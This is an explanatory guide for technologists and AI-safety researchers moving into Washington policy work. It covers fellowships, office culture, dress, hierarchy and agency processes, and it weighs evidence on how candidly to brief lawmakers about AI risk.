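# Moving from Bay Area tech to Washington policy work: advice on culture and norms

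## What is different about Washington, and why do newcomers from the Bay Area need advice?

Engineers and AI researchers who take policy jobs in Washington, D.C. leave the working culture of software companies and research labs for that of Congress, the federal agencies and the organisations that try to influence them. Some also come from two communities that are well established in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong, values explicit reasoning and frank disagreement and has long worried about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, and it supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. Fellowship programmes, career advisers, think-tank staff and former fellows write most of the small body of advice for people moving to Washington, drawing mainly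 on their own experience.

### Where newcomers work

Daily life differs a good deal between a congressional office, a federal agency and a think tank. Congress, known as "the Hill" when people mean the workplace, has 100 senators and 435 representatives, each with a personal office. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from a careers charity with roots in EA, likens these offices to "535 small businesses", each with its own priorities and way of doing things. Staffers research, draft and negotiate for a member or a committee. Those in personal offices often cover a very wide range of subjects with limited guidance, while committee staff cover fewer subjects and have more direct influence on legislation. Weeks of 60 hours or more are common when Congress is in session, and almost every job is tied to one party. Formal credentials matter little, and a strong performer can go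 from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

Agencies carry out the laws that Congress passes. They are huge and specialised, and most of their staff are career civil servants who stay on from one president to the next. 80,000 Hours describes entrenched procedures, an aversion to risk, and hiring so slow that applicants may wait months for a reply. Technical expertise and patience with bureaucracy matter more in agencies than on the Hill.

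A think tank researches policy from outside government and tries to get its proposals adopted. It has no formal power, so its staff depend on the trust of people who have it. Projects run longer and rarely produce results. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a think tank, as saying that if think tanks were judged by whether government adopts their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time."

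Washington has no single culture, so a former Senate staffer's advice may be wrong for the Commerce Department. Some norms are fairly widespread, though. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* tells readers to expect in-person office jobs that are more formal than most in tech or academia, and colleagues whose worldviews differ from their own. It also calls the city "heavy on networking, status, and influence" and warns that having the right ideas is only one part of succeeding there.

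### The Horizon and TechCongress fellowships

A policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement in one of these workplaces that lets an outsider skip much of the ordinary hiring process. 80,000 Hours names the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships as quick ways in.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology in agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to its job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort so far. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the terms for the 2027 cohort. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience, get six months and may go only to think tanks. Fellows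 and senior fellows get twelve months, with the chance of a second term. The training, which is part-time and remote from January to March, covers the mechanics of government, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, the fellows approach the hosts they want, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon then pays the salary, $130,000 at the middle level, and the host directs the work.

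TechCongress works only with Congress, and it trains its fellows in person. Its 2026 fellows spent three weeks of January in orientation before they knew where they would work. TechCongress (2026) describes sessions on committee jurisdictions, memo layout, planning a hearing, and the norms and hierarchies of different offices. The fellows then interviewed with host offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, ten in personal offices and five with committees. A single fellow in Representative Matt Van Epps' office covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

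Early-career fellows in the next round serve for ten months, from January to October 2027, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. They report to a senior staffer and do much the same work as other staff. Senior fellows, who have at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, stay until December and receive a stipend of $100,600, according to the terms reprinted by America's Future (2026).

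Many TechCongress fellows arrive without any government experience. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026), Aleena Khan, who manages the programme, calls it "essentially, a master's in Congress" and says it has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015.

Both programmes know Washington well, and both need applicants. Horizon says the core goal of its fellowship and career accelerator is to maximise the number of people who move into technology policy. It has also sought applicants among rationalists, with a LessWrong post titled *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Khan's essay closes with an invitation to apply. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, a good record for a fellowship. But Horizon picks people who want such careers and then pays for their first job, so the figure is weak evidence that training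 in Washington's norms made the difference. 80,000 Hours also wants more people in AI policy, though it tells readers who find the culture draining to consider research or technical governance instead.

### Specialists, generalists and influence

Most writing on the cultural gap consists of essays by people who know both places and draw on their own observations. The best-known contrast comes from *The Silicon Valley Canon* (2024) by Tanner Greer, a conservative writer on China. Greer describes Washington's person of ideas as a wonk who has mastered a "small mountain", a narrow subject she knows well enough to comment on every line of one arms treaty or explain exactly what a single energy tax credit does. Legislators and regulators call on her for that knowledge. A book or report serves largely to prove her expertise, and other specialists then grant her authority. Greer writes that Silicon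 Valley's technologists discount credentials and assume that anyone clever enough can grasp any subject. They like ideas that apply across many fields, especially counter-intuitive ones.

If Greer is right, reasoning from first principles about an unfamiliar subject will earn a newcomer less respect in Washington than it did at home. His evidence is personal observation. The political scientist Henry Farrell replied within days in *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*. He found no explicit evidence in the essay for Greer's claim that Washington people have little love for books, and countered with what he admits is also an anecdote, a recent dinner at which he and a former Hill staffer had talked about campus novels. Farrell thinks Washington is technocratic and rewards specialised knowledge, while displaying the right shared culture helps people get ahead in Silicon Valley. He limits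 this to foreign policy, the field both men know best, and thinks the specialisation there is fairly recent. Both men agree that Washington rewards depth in one subject, which is the point that matters most to a newcomer. Emmy Ly, a security engineer who interned at TechCongress, likewise tells engineers in *#AskTechCongress* (2025) to pick one niche and commit to it.

In a second essay, *Washington DC is Not a Popularity Contest*, Greer argues that the specialist wants influence. He was answering the investor Paul Graham, who had written that every great city sends ambitious people a message. Silicon Valley's was that you should be more powerful. Washington's, as far as Graham could tell without having lived there, was that who you know matters most. Greer thinks outsiders misunderstand the city because of what they come for. They want to meet an officeholder, so they value the fixer who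 can arrange it, and insiders are happy to sell that service. Among themselves, insiders care about access only so far as it lets them shape what powerful people think. A staffer gains standing when a politician uses a phrase she wrote. The model is George Kennan, the diplomat whose one memo and one essay, at least according to legend, set American foreign policy for half a century.

Greer sees two drawbacks in this ambition. Influence is hard to measure, so think tanks count media mentions instead. And people who spend their careers shaping how others think get little practice running anything. Silicon Valley puts young people in charge of real projects, while Washington mostly reserves the management of projects and people for those who are already old. An engineer used to shipping products may find both drawbacks hard to accept.

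The economist Tyler Cowen describes a related difference in an essay on the Mercatus Center's site. At an informal session in San Francisco on how to improve the world, other participants offered visions of a very different future, such as one in which top scientists work without financial constraints. Cowen, who lives near Washington, thought about which law to change to make a particular bureaucracy behave differently, for a smaller gain. He concluded that the country has two intellectual centres, one legalistic and one built on engineering, and that they understand each other poorly. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one meeting, but his example of Washington talent, a Treasury official who knows all about accelerated tax depreciation, fits Greer's image of small mountains.

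In *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart traces the divide between "suits" and "hoodies" to different views of government, of how change happens and of what makes a career meaningful. But she also cautions that culture is "squishy", is hard to measure and can vary dramatically within a single organisation. Her example is the CIA, where an analyst would describe the clandestine service as another world.

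*AI Is a New Input in Young People's Career Calculus*, a 2026 essay from the POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff, compares careers in the two places, drawing on conversations with the writer's peers. Young people in San Francisco weigh salary against equity, and a failed start-up doesn't hurt their résumé. In Washington they take a low-paid, prestigious first job for the opportunities it leads to, and gain credibility from the institution's name. A newcomer from a start-up that nobody on the Hill has heard of lacks that credibility.

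Some of the gap also comes from inattention. In *Same Reality, Different Worlds* (2025), the consultant Katie Harbath describes spending a week in Silicon Valley and telling a few people at AI companies that the House was about to pass the Take It Down Act that day, which they hadn't known. Harbath sells advice to clients caught between the two places, so she has a stake in the gap being wide, and a few conversations are weak evidence about an industry. But her story suggests that some newcomers will arrive without having followed even the legislation that affects their own field.

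### The one survey

Only one of these accounts uses anything like systematic data. In 2017 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Copia Institute published *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington and Silicon Valley*. They interviewed people from technology and from international security policy, then ran a more detailed online survey. They chose participants for their experience, promised them anonymity, and collected all responses before the 2016 election. They call the sample "relatively small and nonscientific" and do not give its size.

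Nearly 80% of the survey respondents rated collaboration between the technology and policy communities as poor or very poor. That percentage means little without a sample size, and the comments are more useful. Participants often brought up pace, saying that policy people hold long, repetitive, exploratory meetings, while technology people expect short ones with a purpose. Their most frequent complaint was that meetings that seemed productive often had no follow-up. An earlier CNAS study recorded the term "tech tourism" for one version of this, in which officials visit companies with no defined objective and no plan for what to do afterwards.

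In a study by CNAS and the Copia Institute, technology respondents regularly criticised policymakers' lack of technical knowledge, but hardly anyone on either side raised technologists' inexperience with policy as much of a limitation. CNAS and the Copia Institute suspect this reflects a stereotype that engineers can do anything and liberal-arts graduates cannot handle science. This may be the study's most useful finding for someone about to move, because neither side is likely to mention this gap in their knowledge. The study is nearly a decade old, though, and it asked how companies and security officials work together, not how an engineer settles into a Senate office.

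### Why newcomers do not simply pick the norms up

Newcomers may not be able to absorb all this in a few months by watching colleagues, partly because professional competence is mostly tacit knowledge, which people learn by working in an institution and seldom write down. An experienced official has a feel for which proposals will survive internal review and where real influence departs from formal authority, but would struggle to teach it. Rationalists, by contrast, have turned many of their norms into named concepts. "Steelmanning" means stating an opponent's case in its strongest form, and a "double crux" is the claim on which a disagreement turns for both sides. Someone can teach either in an hour. Unspoken professional rules tend to surface only when somebody breaks one, and the resulting awkwardness can push rationalists and professionals further apart. This contrast comes from AI safety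 circles, where rationalists and former officials work together, so it applies to Washington only by analogy.

Published advice about working in Washington leaves some of its norms unexplained. 80,000 Hours tells prospective congressional interns that they will probably spend much of their time answering phones, but that the job is worth having for the tacit knowledge and contacts. It also warns that a particular office's culture is hard to research from outside, and suggests asking current and former staff. On TechCongress's blog, Ly set out to record the field's "unspoken habits and expectations." She recommends choosing a niche, reading and writing a great deal, and getting to know people. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover details such as when a new staffer should speak in a meeting.

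CNAS and the Copia Institute see some hope in "translators", people who have worked in or with both communities. They attribute Defense Secretary Ash Carter's moderately good reception in Silicon Valley largely to his scientific background and his ability to talk with both engineers and policymakers.

Case discussions can also draw out tacit knowledge. Someone presents a concrete AI proposal, and people from different institutions explain how it would fare in theirs, including which office would object and at what stage. Officials who can't state their principles in the abstract can often do this easily. TechCongress's orientation includes a similar exercise, in which two former fellows took the 2026 cohort through bills they had worked on, one on algorithmic accountability and the other on national data privacy. TechCongress describes these sessions warmly but reports no measure of what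 the fellows learned.

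## How should a newcomer dress and deal with rank?

### Dress

An engineer starting on the Hill should wear a suit on the first day and copy colleagues after that. Guides for interns mostly agree on this, partly because they reuse each other's tips. Roll Call (2014), a newspaper that covers Congress, told interns to wear a suit on day one, even in recess. After that, it recommended a suit, or at least a jacket, whenever Congress is in session, and dressing up whenever the boss is in town. Most offices relax their dress codes when Congress is out. Chin, of the University of Texas at Dallas, reprints the same tips for interns in congressional offices, lobbying firms and nonprofits.

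Junior staff should be slower than others to dress down when Congress is in recess. Roll Call's *Hill Internships 101* (2011) warned interns not to wear sandals, no matter what their boss wore, because an internship is "like a three-month job interview." Newer advice is a little looser. In Texas A&M's *Dressing for Success on Capitol Hill* (2023), an intern says jeans are fine with a nice blouse or blazer when Congress is out of session. House CAO's *Welcome to the CAO Internship Program* accepts business casual on the first day, but its interns work for the House's administrative support office, not for a member.

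Formal rules cover very little of how to dress or deal with rank. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Dress Code Resolution* (2023) requires business attire on the Senate floor, which for men includes a coat, a tie and long trousers. It doesn't define business attire for women, and it can be changed only by a two-thirds vote of all senators. Senators adopted it days after Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had allowed casual clothes on the floor. WUSF's *Suit yourselves* (2023) reports that all but three Republican senators signed a letter telling him to reverse that decision. In the Congressional Record (2023), Schumer concedes that the Senate had "never had an official dress code" and supports a formal one.

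In the House, the Speaker asks members to wear "appropriate business attire" in the chamber. The Speaker's policies, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), also keep a member's personal staff off the floor except while that member's amendment is pending. The dress rule will therefore seldom apply to a fellow in a personal office, but staff dress to that standard anyway. Roll Call's *How to Dress for Success on Capitol Hill* (2015) printed a letter from a mid-level staffer, fairly new to an office, who asked whether two senior colleagues' unflattering comments about the staffer's bright clothes were a hint.

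Agencies vary more. Federal Times reports that social norms have kept federal dress fairly steady without a government-wide code, though people at the Forest Service or in food inspection dress for safety. Some people feel these norms more strongly than others. A former aide in the Biden White House told Marie Claire that she felt extra pressure to blend in as one of the few Black women in the room. She later wore Barbie-pink suits when the president was elsewhere. The guides have little on think tanks. For any workplace where the standard is unclear, the UC Davis Washington Program's *Women's Dress* sensibly recommends asking the supervisor what "business casual" means there and checking the day's meetings before dressing down.

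Technologists have sometimes won exemptions from the dress code. Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who helped repair HealthCare.gov, came to the White House in 2014 to run the new US Digital Service, a team that fixes government websites. Government Executive's *Innovation in Government is Not Going to Come From a Guy* (2014) describes him wearing rumpled khakis. He thought the dress code mattered for recruitment. In The Hill's *White House promises*, he says that asking about it was the quickest way for engineers to ask whether the government was "actually going to listen." He did own one suit, which he told an interviewer in East Idaho News' *US Digital Service Administrator Looks to Silicon Valley to Fix Washington* he wore when he knew he would see the president.

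The staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, went further. Fortune (2025) describes men in their twenties, in T-shirts and blazers, questioning agency staff about what they did all day. The Daily Beast reports that President Trump remarked on the T-shirts while praising the wearers' intelligence. Musk wore a "tech support" T-shirt to meetings with the president. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *What Elon Musk’s Suit Says About Trump and Power* (2025), read this as a display of power, since he could dress down "where all others must dress up." The same White House had mocked Ukraine's president for coming without a suit. The Daily Beast reports that a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary what the dress code was.

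Musk and his staff had the president's protection, so their clothes are poor evidence that a first-year fellow can wear a T-shirt to a hearing. The intern guides suggest that dress norms have loosened somewhat since 2014, mostly when Congress is in recess, but the guides are only a handful of anecdotes.

### Who does what in a congressional office

Rank matters more than clothes, and it is fairly easy to learn in a House office. Baillee Brown worked for Representative Scott Peters of San Diego for ten years, starting as his scheduler and ending as his chief of staff. In Statecraft's *How a Congressional Office Actually Works*, she describes an office of about ten people, four or five of them on the legislative team. The usual job ladder is as follows.

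| Position | Usual work |
|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Manages the staff, deals with outside groups on the member's behalf and keeps the office to the member's priorities |
| Legislative director | Runs the legislative team and its agenda |
| Legislative assistant | Covers a set of issues, helps prepare bills and hearings, and recommends votes |
| Legislative correspondent | Sorts and answers constituents' letters, emails and calls |
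| Staff assistant | Receives visitors and runs the front desk |
| Intern | Helps with mail, calls and visitors |

A communications team works alongside the legislative staff and any fellows, and reviews the remarks they write for the member. Offices set their own titles, pay and promotions, so two people with the same title may have different standing.

The member decides how to vote and what position to take, but staff shape most of what the member sees before deciding. Suppose constituents start writing in about an unfamiliar foreign crisis. The legislative correspondent groups the letters and asks the legislative assistant who covers that issue what the member thinks. If the member has no view yet, the office has to work one out. Brown once covered eight issue areas, including housing, tax and immigration, and she says no one can be an expert in that many.

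The scheduler has more influence than the title suggests. Statecraft's interviewer remembered an internship in which the scheduler "called all the shots" and the chief of staff often followed. People had warned Brown that the job was administrative and junior, but she found that it taught her more about being a chief of staff than her legislative work did, because a scheduler has to see everything from the member's side. The member's time is the scarcest thing in the office, and the scheduler turns down most people who ask for it. Brown first checked whether a meeting included a constituent, and an AI researcher from Berkeley would not have counted as one in a San Diego office. A visitor who is curt with the scheduler, or visibly disappointed to get a meeting with staff, has forgotten that the office is doing them a favour.

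### Getting work through an agency

Agencies and the White House have far more people who can delay a piece of work, and they are harder to identify. Jordan Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, a conversation from May 2026, has the fullest account. One guest, Kumar Garg, worked in the White House's science office and now helps donors fund science and technology. Garg routinely asked how ideas had got into the president's budget. Colleagues told him that a budget examiner at the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the budget, writes the first draft. He invited the examiner for coffee and learned that drafting starts in spring, months before anything reaches the president. The examiner then offered to put Garg's questions to the agency. A newcomer who waited for the November meeting would have missed the stage when one mid-level official could add an idea.

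Garg also learned what each office considered its own work. Speechwriters didn't want policy staff editing their words, but they welcomed a striking fact. The communications team cared about images, so he showed them a photograph of a wind turbine before he explained the policy. Another office flew in sixty mayors and regarded the visit itself as the goal, and Garg got the list of names and planned what to pitch to the mayors.

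Newcomers also have to work out what a meeting is for. Garg recalls that Tim Geithner, the former Treasury secretary, used to ask his staff whether they were going into a "we care" meeting, held to show concern, or a "we decide" meeting, which look the same from inside. Technology people complained to CNAS and the Copia Institute about meetings with no follow-up, and some of those may have been "we care" meetings.

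A single opponent can block a proposal for years. Garg still gets emails from people who have finally won because the person in their way "died or left government." Even after a proposal becomes law, the official who enforces it, the court that reviews it and the company that complies with it will each read it differently. Neil Chilson, a software engineer who became a lawyer and then chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made this point in an interview with *Launchpad*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter. He thinks engineers tend to treat law as code that executes itself.

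DOGE bypassed the agencies' chain of command. In the interview that The Daily Beast reported, Trump presented Musk's team as a remedy for officials who don't carry out orders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some DOGE staffers hold high-powered jobs at multiple federal agencies* (2025) describes Gavin Kliger, a DOGE engineer in his mid-twenties, arriving at Internal Revenue Service headquarters that February. He placed five government laptops on a conference table and told senior officials he was there to root out waste, fraud and abuse. Kliger could talk to them like this because the White House backed him. A fellow who goes around an official has no such backing, and will probably need that official's agreement on the next document.

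### Assigned work or your own agenda

Jarom Gordon, who works at Horizon and was recently a congressional intern, thinks newcomers should defer until they have earned more freedom. His guide for summer interns, which Launchpad ran in June 2026, is partly a joke (the editors warn of "wholly made-up data"), but his advice about offices is serious. Supervisors give the interns they like more substantive work and more room to steer their own projects. He writes that an intern who can't be trusted with the mail won't be trusted with anything closer to policy. A congressional intern writing for Hamilton College is blunter: "know your place within the office." Wei, who also came to the Hill from outside government, encourages less deference and tells interns to speak up when they see an inefficient process and propose a fix.

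Gordon is writing for people who want a job by September. Remco Zwetsloot, his colleague at Horizon and Schneider's other guest, worries about what happens after they get one. Some people expect their office to assign them something good to do, then find that it has no clear agenda. They can spend two years responding to whatever comes in and leave without changing anything. Zwetsloot asks them what they want to be different in two years. Garg similarly dislikes the word "portfolio" because it refers to the topics a job covers but not to any result.

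Zwetsloot gives the example of a technology entrepreneur who, before moving, couldn't see why anyone needed a special term for picking an outcome and working backwards from it, because he thought that was just how people did things. Three months later he said he understood, having sat through many meetings with people who had a portfolio but no outcome in mind.

More prestigious jobs may make this worse. People used to ask Garg why he didn't move to an office with daily access to the president. He would answer that staff there get handed the emergency of the day. If a strike is about to close the airports, preventing it becomes their goal, whatever they had planned that morning.

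Staffers still answer to their boss. Zwetsloot told Schneider that elected representatives set the direction, and that a staffer's role isn't necessarily to make the world the way the staffer wants it. He gives the opposite advice to people so sure of their idea that they expect everyone to agree once they've explained it, telling them that they need patience and may have to compromise. I suspect many AI researchers are like this, at least about AI.

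Zwetsloot's warning that humility can paralyse is about a different problem. In *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute*, his own summary of the conversation, he applies it to people, often academics, who put off entering policy to understand their field a little better first. He thinks they should move sooner, because it is hard to know from outside what they need to learn.

For these people he quotes a colleague, a former Hill fellow: "Your job is not to be the expert. Your job is to mobilize expertise." A legislative assistant with eight issue areas has to recognise what she doesn't know and find someone who does, sometimes within two hours. She might call the Congressional Research Service, whose impartial specialists answer staff questions, then turn the answer into something the member can use. Specialists may find this deflating. In his science office, Garg saw no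 good correlation between people's skill at science and their skill at policymaking.

The saying partly reconciles Gordon with Zwetsloot, because finding the right expert at short notice is assigned work that takes initiative. But it doesn't settle who chooses the question. A fellow could spend two years gathering excellent advice on whatever questions came in and still end up where Zwetsloot fears.

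David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation for TechCongress, found that fellows could take on significant responsibility within two months if they read their colleagues' cues. Shorr describes the adjustment as learning what is practical, and "less about paying dues." He interviewed ten fellows from the programme's first three classes, five of them in the third month of their placements, and seven of the senior staff who supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans.

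One fellow said he probably made more work for his colleagues at first, because they had to fix what he did. He did small tasks for them until they trusted him, and within a couple of months his supervisor thought he was ready to take his own meetings. Another, who was new to policy, had dismissed all the talking as people "signaling like they're doing work." He came to see it as the work itself, a way to compare perspectives before advising someone with a lot of power.

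Supervisors also wanted fellows to bring ideas, and one said the most successful fellows push their offices somewhat. How far they can push depends on the office. One supervisor kept fellows off politically charged topics, while another thought fellows had better political instincts than people credited them with. One fellow said that in a badly run office, success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for," and colleagues competed fiercely to do it.

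This is a small and friendly sample. Shorr wrote that he wasn't probing for weaknesses, and he put questions about how the programme operates in a separate confidential report. Still, he heard from both fellows and supervisors, and their accounts support Gordon's order of events, though over a much shorter period than two years. One fellow found out what the member cared about, worked out where his own knowledge was relevant, and then looked for something useful that nobody else was doing. The supervisors would have let him go beyond the member's existing interests, since a technologist may spot openings that neither the member nor the senior staff know to look for.

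## How directly should a newcomer speak to policymakers?

A technologist who spots an opportunity the rest of the office has missed still has to persuade people to take it. Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that explaining an idea well is only part of convincing someone. Engineers often expect that to be enough, but the speaker also has to find out what the other person wants, and can't assume that everyone is after the truth in the same way.

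### Why a clear explanation may not settle a dispute

Chilson sees the same mistake when people who work in AI propose state laws. When he warns them that a state's attorney general might not define AI as they do, they ask why anyone would use a different meaning from the one everybody knows. He tells them that the attorney general has different motives.

Suppose a state requires safety reports from developers of "advanced AI systems", and the law's drafters have five large laboratories in mind. The attorney general, who enforces the law, plans to run for governor. Voters are angry about software that denies insurance claims, so she reads "advanced" to cover that software and sues an insurer. Explaining the definition to her won't help, because she already understands what the drafters meant. They should have asked beforehand what each person with power over the law would want from it. Chilson's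 team built redteam.law to help with this. A user uploads an AI bill, and the site creates characters who might use or abuse it, including an attorney general with presidential ambitions.

His interviewer, Remco Zwetsloot, had encountered a more extreme case. At lunch at OpenAI in 2018, a colleague asked why everyone acted as if policy were so complicated. Zwetsloot gave the example of an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target. The colleague proposed a contract between the United States and China under which whichever country accidentally sank an aircraft carrier would pay $5 billion, and both would move on.

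Chilson calls the missing skill "translation." People can approach a technical problem through research, but to solve a political problem they have to build a coalition around what people need and want. A translator understands the technical cause well enough to explain it in a way that gets people to adopt a solution. Without translators, politicians pass measures that satisfy them but don't work, or technologists explain dangers unrelated to the harms people see around them. Some of the skill is vocabulary, but much more is understanding people, and Chilson knows of no good curriculum for it.

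Chilson leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and generally distrusts ambitious regulation, so he has reason to notice laws that go wrong. But his point about explanation doesn't depend on his politics. An older blog post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls it a "critical fallacy" to think that legislators with a technologist's facts would reach the technologist's conclusions, because legislators also have to weigh values, priorities and trade-offs. When its author had to explain cloud computing to policy people, he left out data centre design and compared the cloud to the efficiencies that big-box retailers brought to shopping.

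### Wasil's meetings with staffers in 2023

Akash Wasil tried explaining AI risk to Congress in May and June 2023. He posts on LessWrong as Orpheus and described the trip there in a dialogue with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, on its response to a federal request for comments about AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of ideas such as licensing the most advanced systems. He had done little policy work before. Of the 10 to 20 people in AI governance he consulted, the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One fairly prominent person told him not to go.

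He got about 50 to 70 meetings, largely by sending a short mass email to staffers who covered technology. In it he said where he worked, what CAIS did and that he was preparing the federal comment. He doubts he could have got so many meetings on any other subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and staffers with many other priorities wanted someone to explain what a large language model was.

Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or correspondents. He would ask whether they had questions or wanted to hear about his work, and they usually asked him to start. He introduced himself and CAIS, said he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined his regulatory ideas. After CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, he cited that too. When he paused for questions, staffers asked about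 extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

About 10% of offices told him their member was very interested and was considering introducing legislation or playing a core part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill forward. He thinks finding and getting to know them was probably most of what the trip achieved. Many others seemed worried but had no plans to do anything, and were glad somebody else was working on it.

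Wasil warns that it's hard to judge how useful the meetings were, because staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that he wasted their time. He puts more weight on what some staffers did afterwards. They introduced him to colleagues, sent him drafts their offices were working on and, in two cases, introduced him to a member of Congress. These actions are better evidence than thanks that a meeting was useful, though he doesn't report that any bill changed as a result.

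His practical lessons are mostly about what to bring. Many staffers asked for draft legislation, and he thinks they would have taken him more seriously if he'd had some. His response to the federal request ran to more than 20 pages, and he would now write something much shorter. Halfway through, he began carrying a one-pager, a single printed sheet explaining who he was and what he proposed, and he would now carry one from the start. He also found that people loved business cards.

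He would also now give more prominence to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In 2023 he listed it among other threats and rarely made it his main point. His meetings are therefore evidence that staffers would listen to a stranger talk about security risks from AI, but he never tested the more direct approach he came to favour.

Wasil's account of the trip is also dated. In a later note, he wrote that advocates no longer needed to establish that AI matters for national security. He suggested that they bring concrete proposals and explain specific dangers, especially that AI systems might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He also reminded them that American officials judge a proposal by American interests, which people who argue on behalf of "humanity" tend to forget. By 2026, members of Congress were taking up the subject themselves. IAPP's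 *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers and a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A newcomer who repeats Wasil's introductory talk today may bore the staffer.

### Should advocates soften what they believe?

The main reason to speak cautiously is to protect credibility. A staffer who decides that one visitor is a crank may turn down the next person with the same concern, so a clumsy newcomer can damage work that others have spent years on. Wasil heard this fear often in Washington and calls it genuine and reasonable. He also thinks some people there would lose influence if they said everything they believed. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that advocates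 who overstate threats without expertise become harder to believe about real ones. Chilson warns that technologists can lose the credibility they earned through public work if they seem not to take a staffer's job or time seriously. He advises anyone who has never been in a policymaker's office to get advice first.

Wasil accepts the concern but thinks people in AI policy took it much too far. He argues for what he calls high-directness advocacy, in which speakers mainly try to convey what they believe rather than what will appeal to the audience. He found that the culture around AI policy discouraged him and his peers from doing this and considerably slowed new efforts. Experienced people warned newcomers off instead of giving them tips and describing specific ways a meeting might go wrong. He also worries about people who conform to gain influence and then never use it.

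He bases his view of the size of this effect on his own impression. It gets some support from his finding that hardly any of the specialists he consulted had met a staffer, at a time when staffers were eager for meetings. Caution has a downside if it keeps people who understand AI out of offices where staff know little about it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, goes further. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people in AI policy are being "far too cowardly". He thinks listeners are good at noticing shame, so a speaker who presents a belief as embarrassing teaches them to treat it that way. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work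 out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

Soares also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book with that title, though Soares reports it in an essay that also asks readers to pre-order the book. Most elected officials declined to comment publicly, including some members of Congress who had praised it in private. This is mixed news for a newcomer, since a member who agrees in private may still not act.

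Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. His friend, who helped write the bill, concluded that it was already slightly too controversial and might have survived if watered down. Soares points to politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, who spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry in a race with China. He thinks they never understood the bill as a response to extinction risk, and that people who expect everyone to die look suspicious when they ask for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both views.

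One of the critics who replied to Soares argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it because it was stronger. Soares answered that he had wanted a different kind of bill, aimed squarely at extinction. As he remembered it, he had advised at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but more likely to improve the debate. They disagreed partly about what a bill is for. A fellow whose boss wants to pass something usually can't choose to lose a vote in order to change the debate, though an outside advocate can.

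### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The best evidence for candour comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) reports that one in three publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged the extinction risk and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Like Wasil, García Martínez found lawmakers and their staff too polite to say that a meeting had gone badly, so she measures success by public support and introductions.

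When ControlAI showed its draft to a number of staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports over 100 supporters by February, after 140 introductory briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) counts 125 by May, with about three staff doing the briefing. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

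These numbers show that insiders can be too pessimistic about what a politician will sign, but they are weaker evidence that candour changes policy. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads consider extinction risk a global priority, and that is easier to sign than a personal prediction of doom. ControlAI also didn't try a softer statement on a comparable group of lawmakers.

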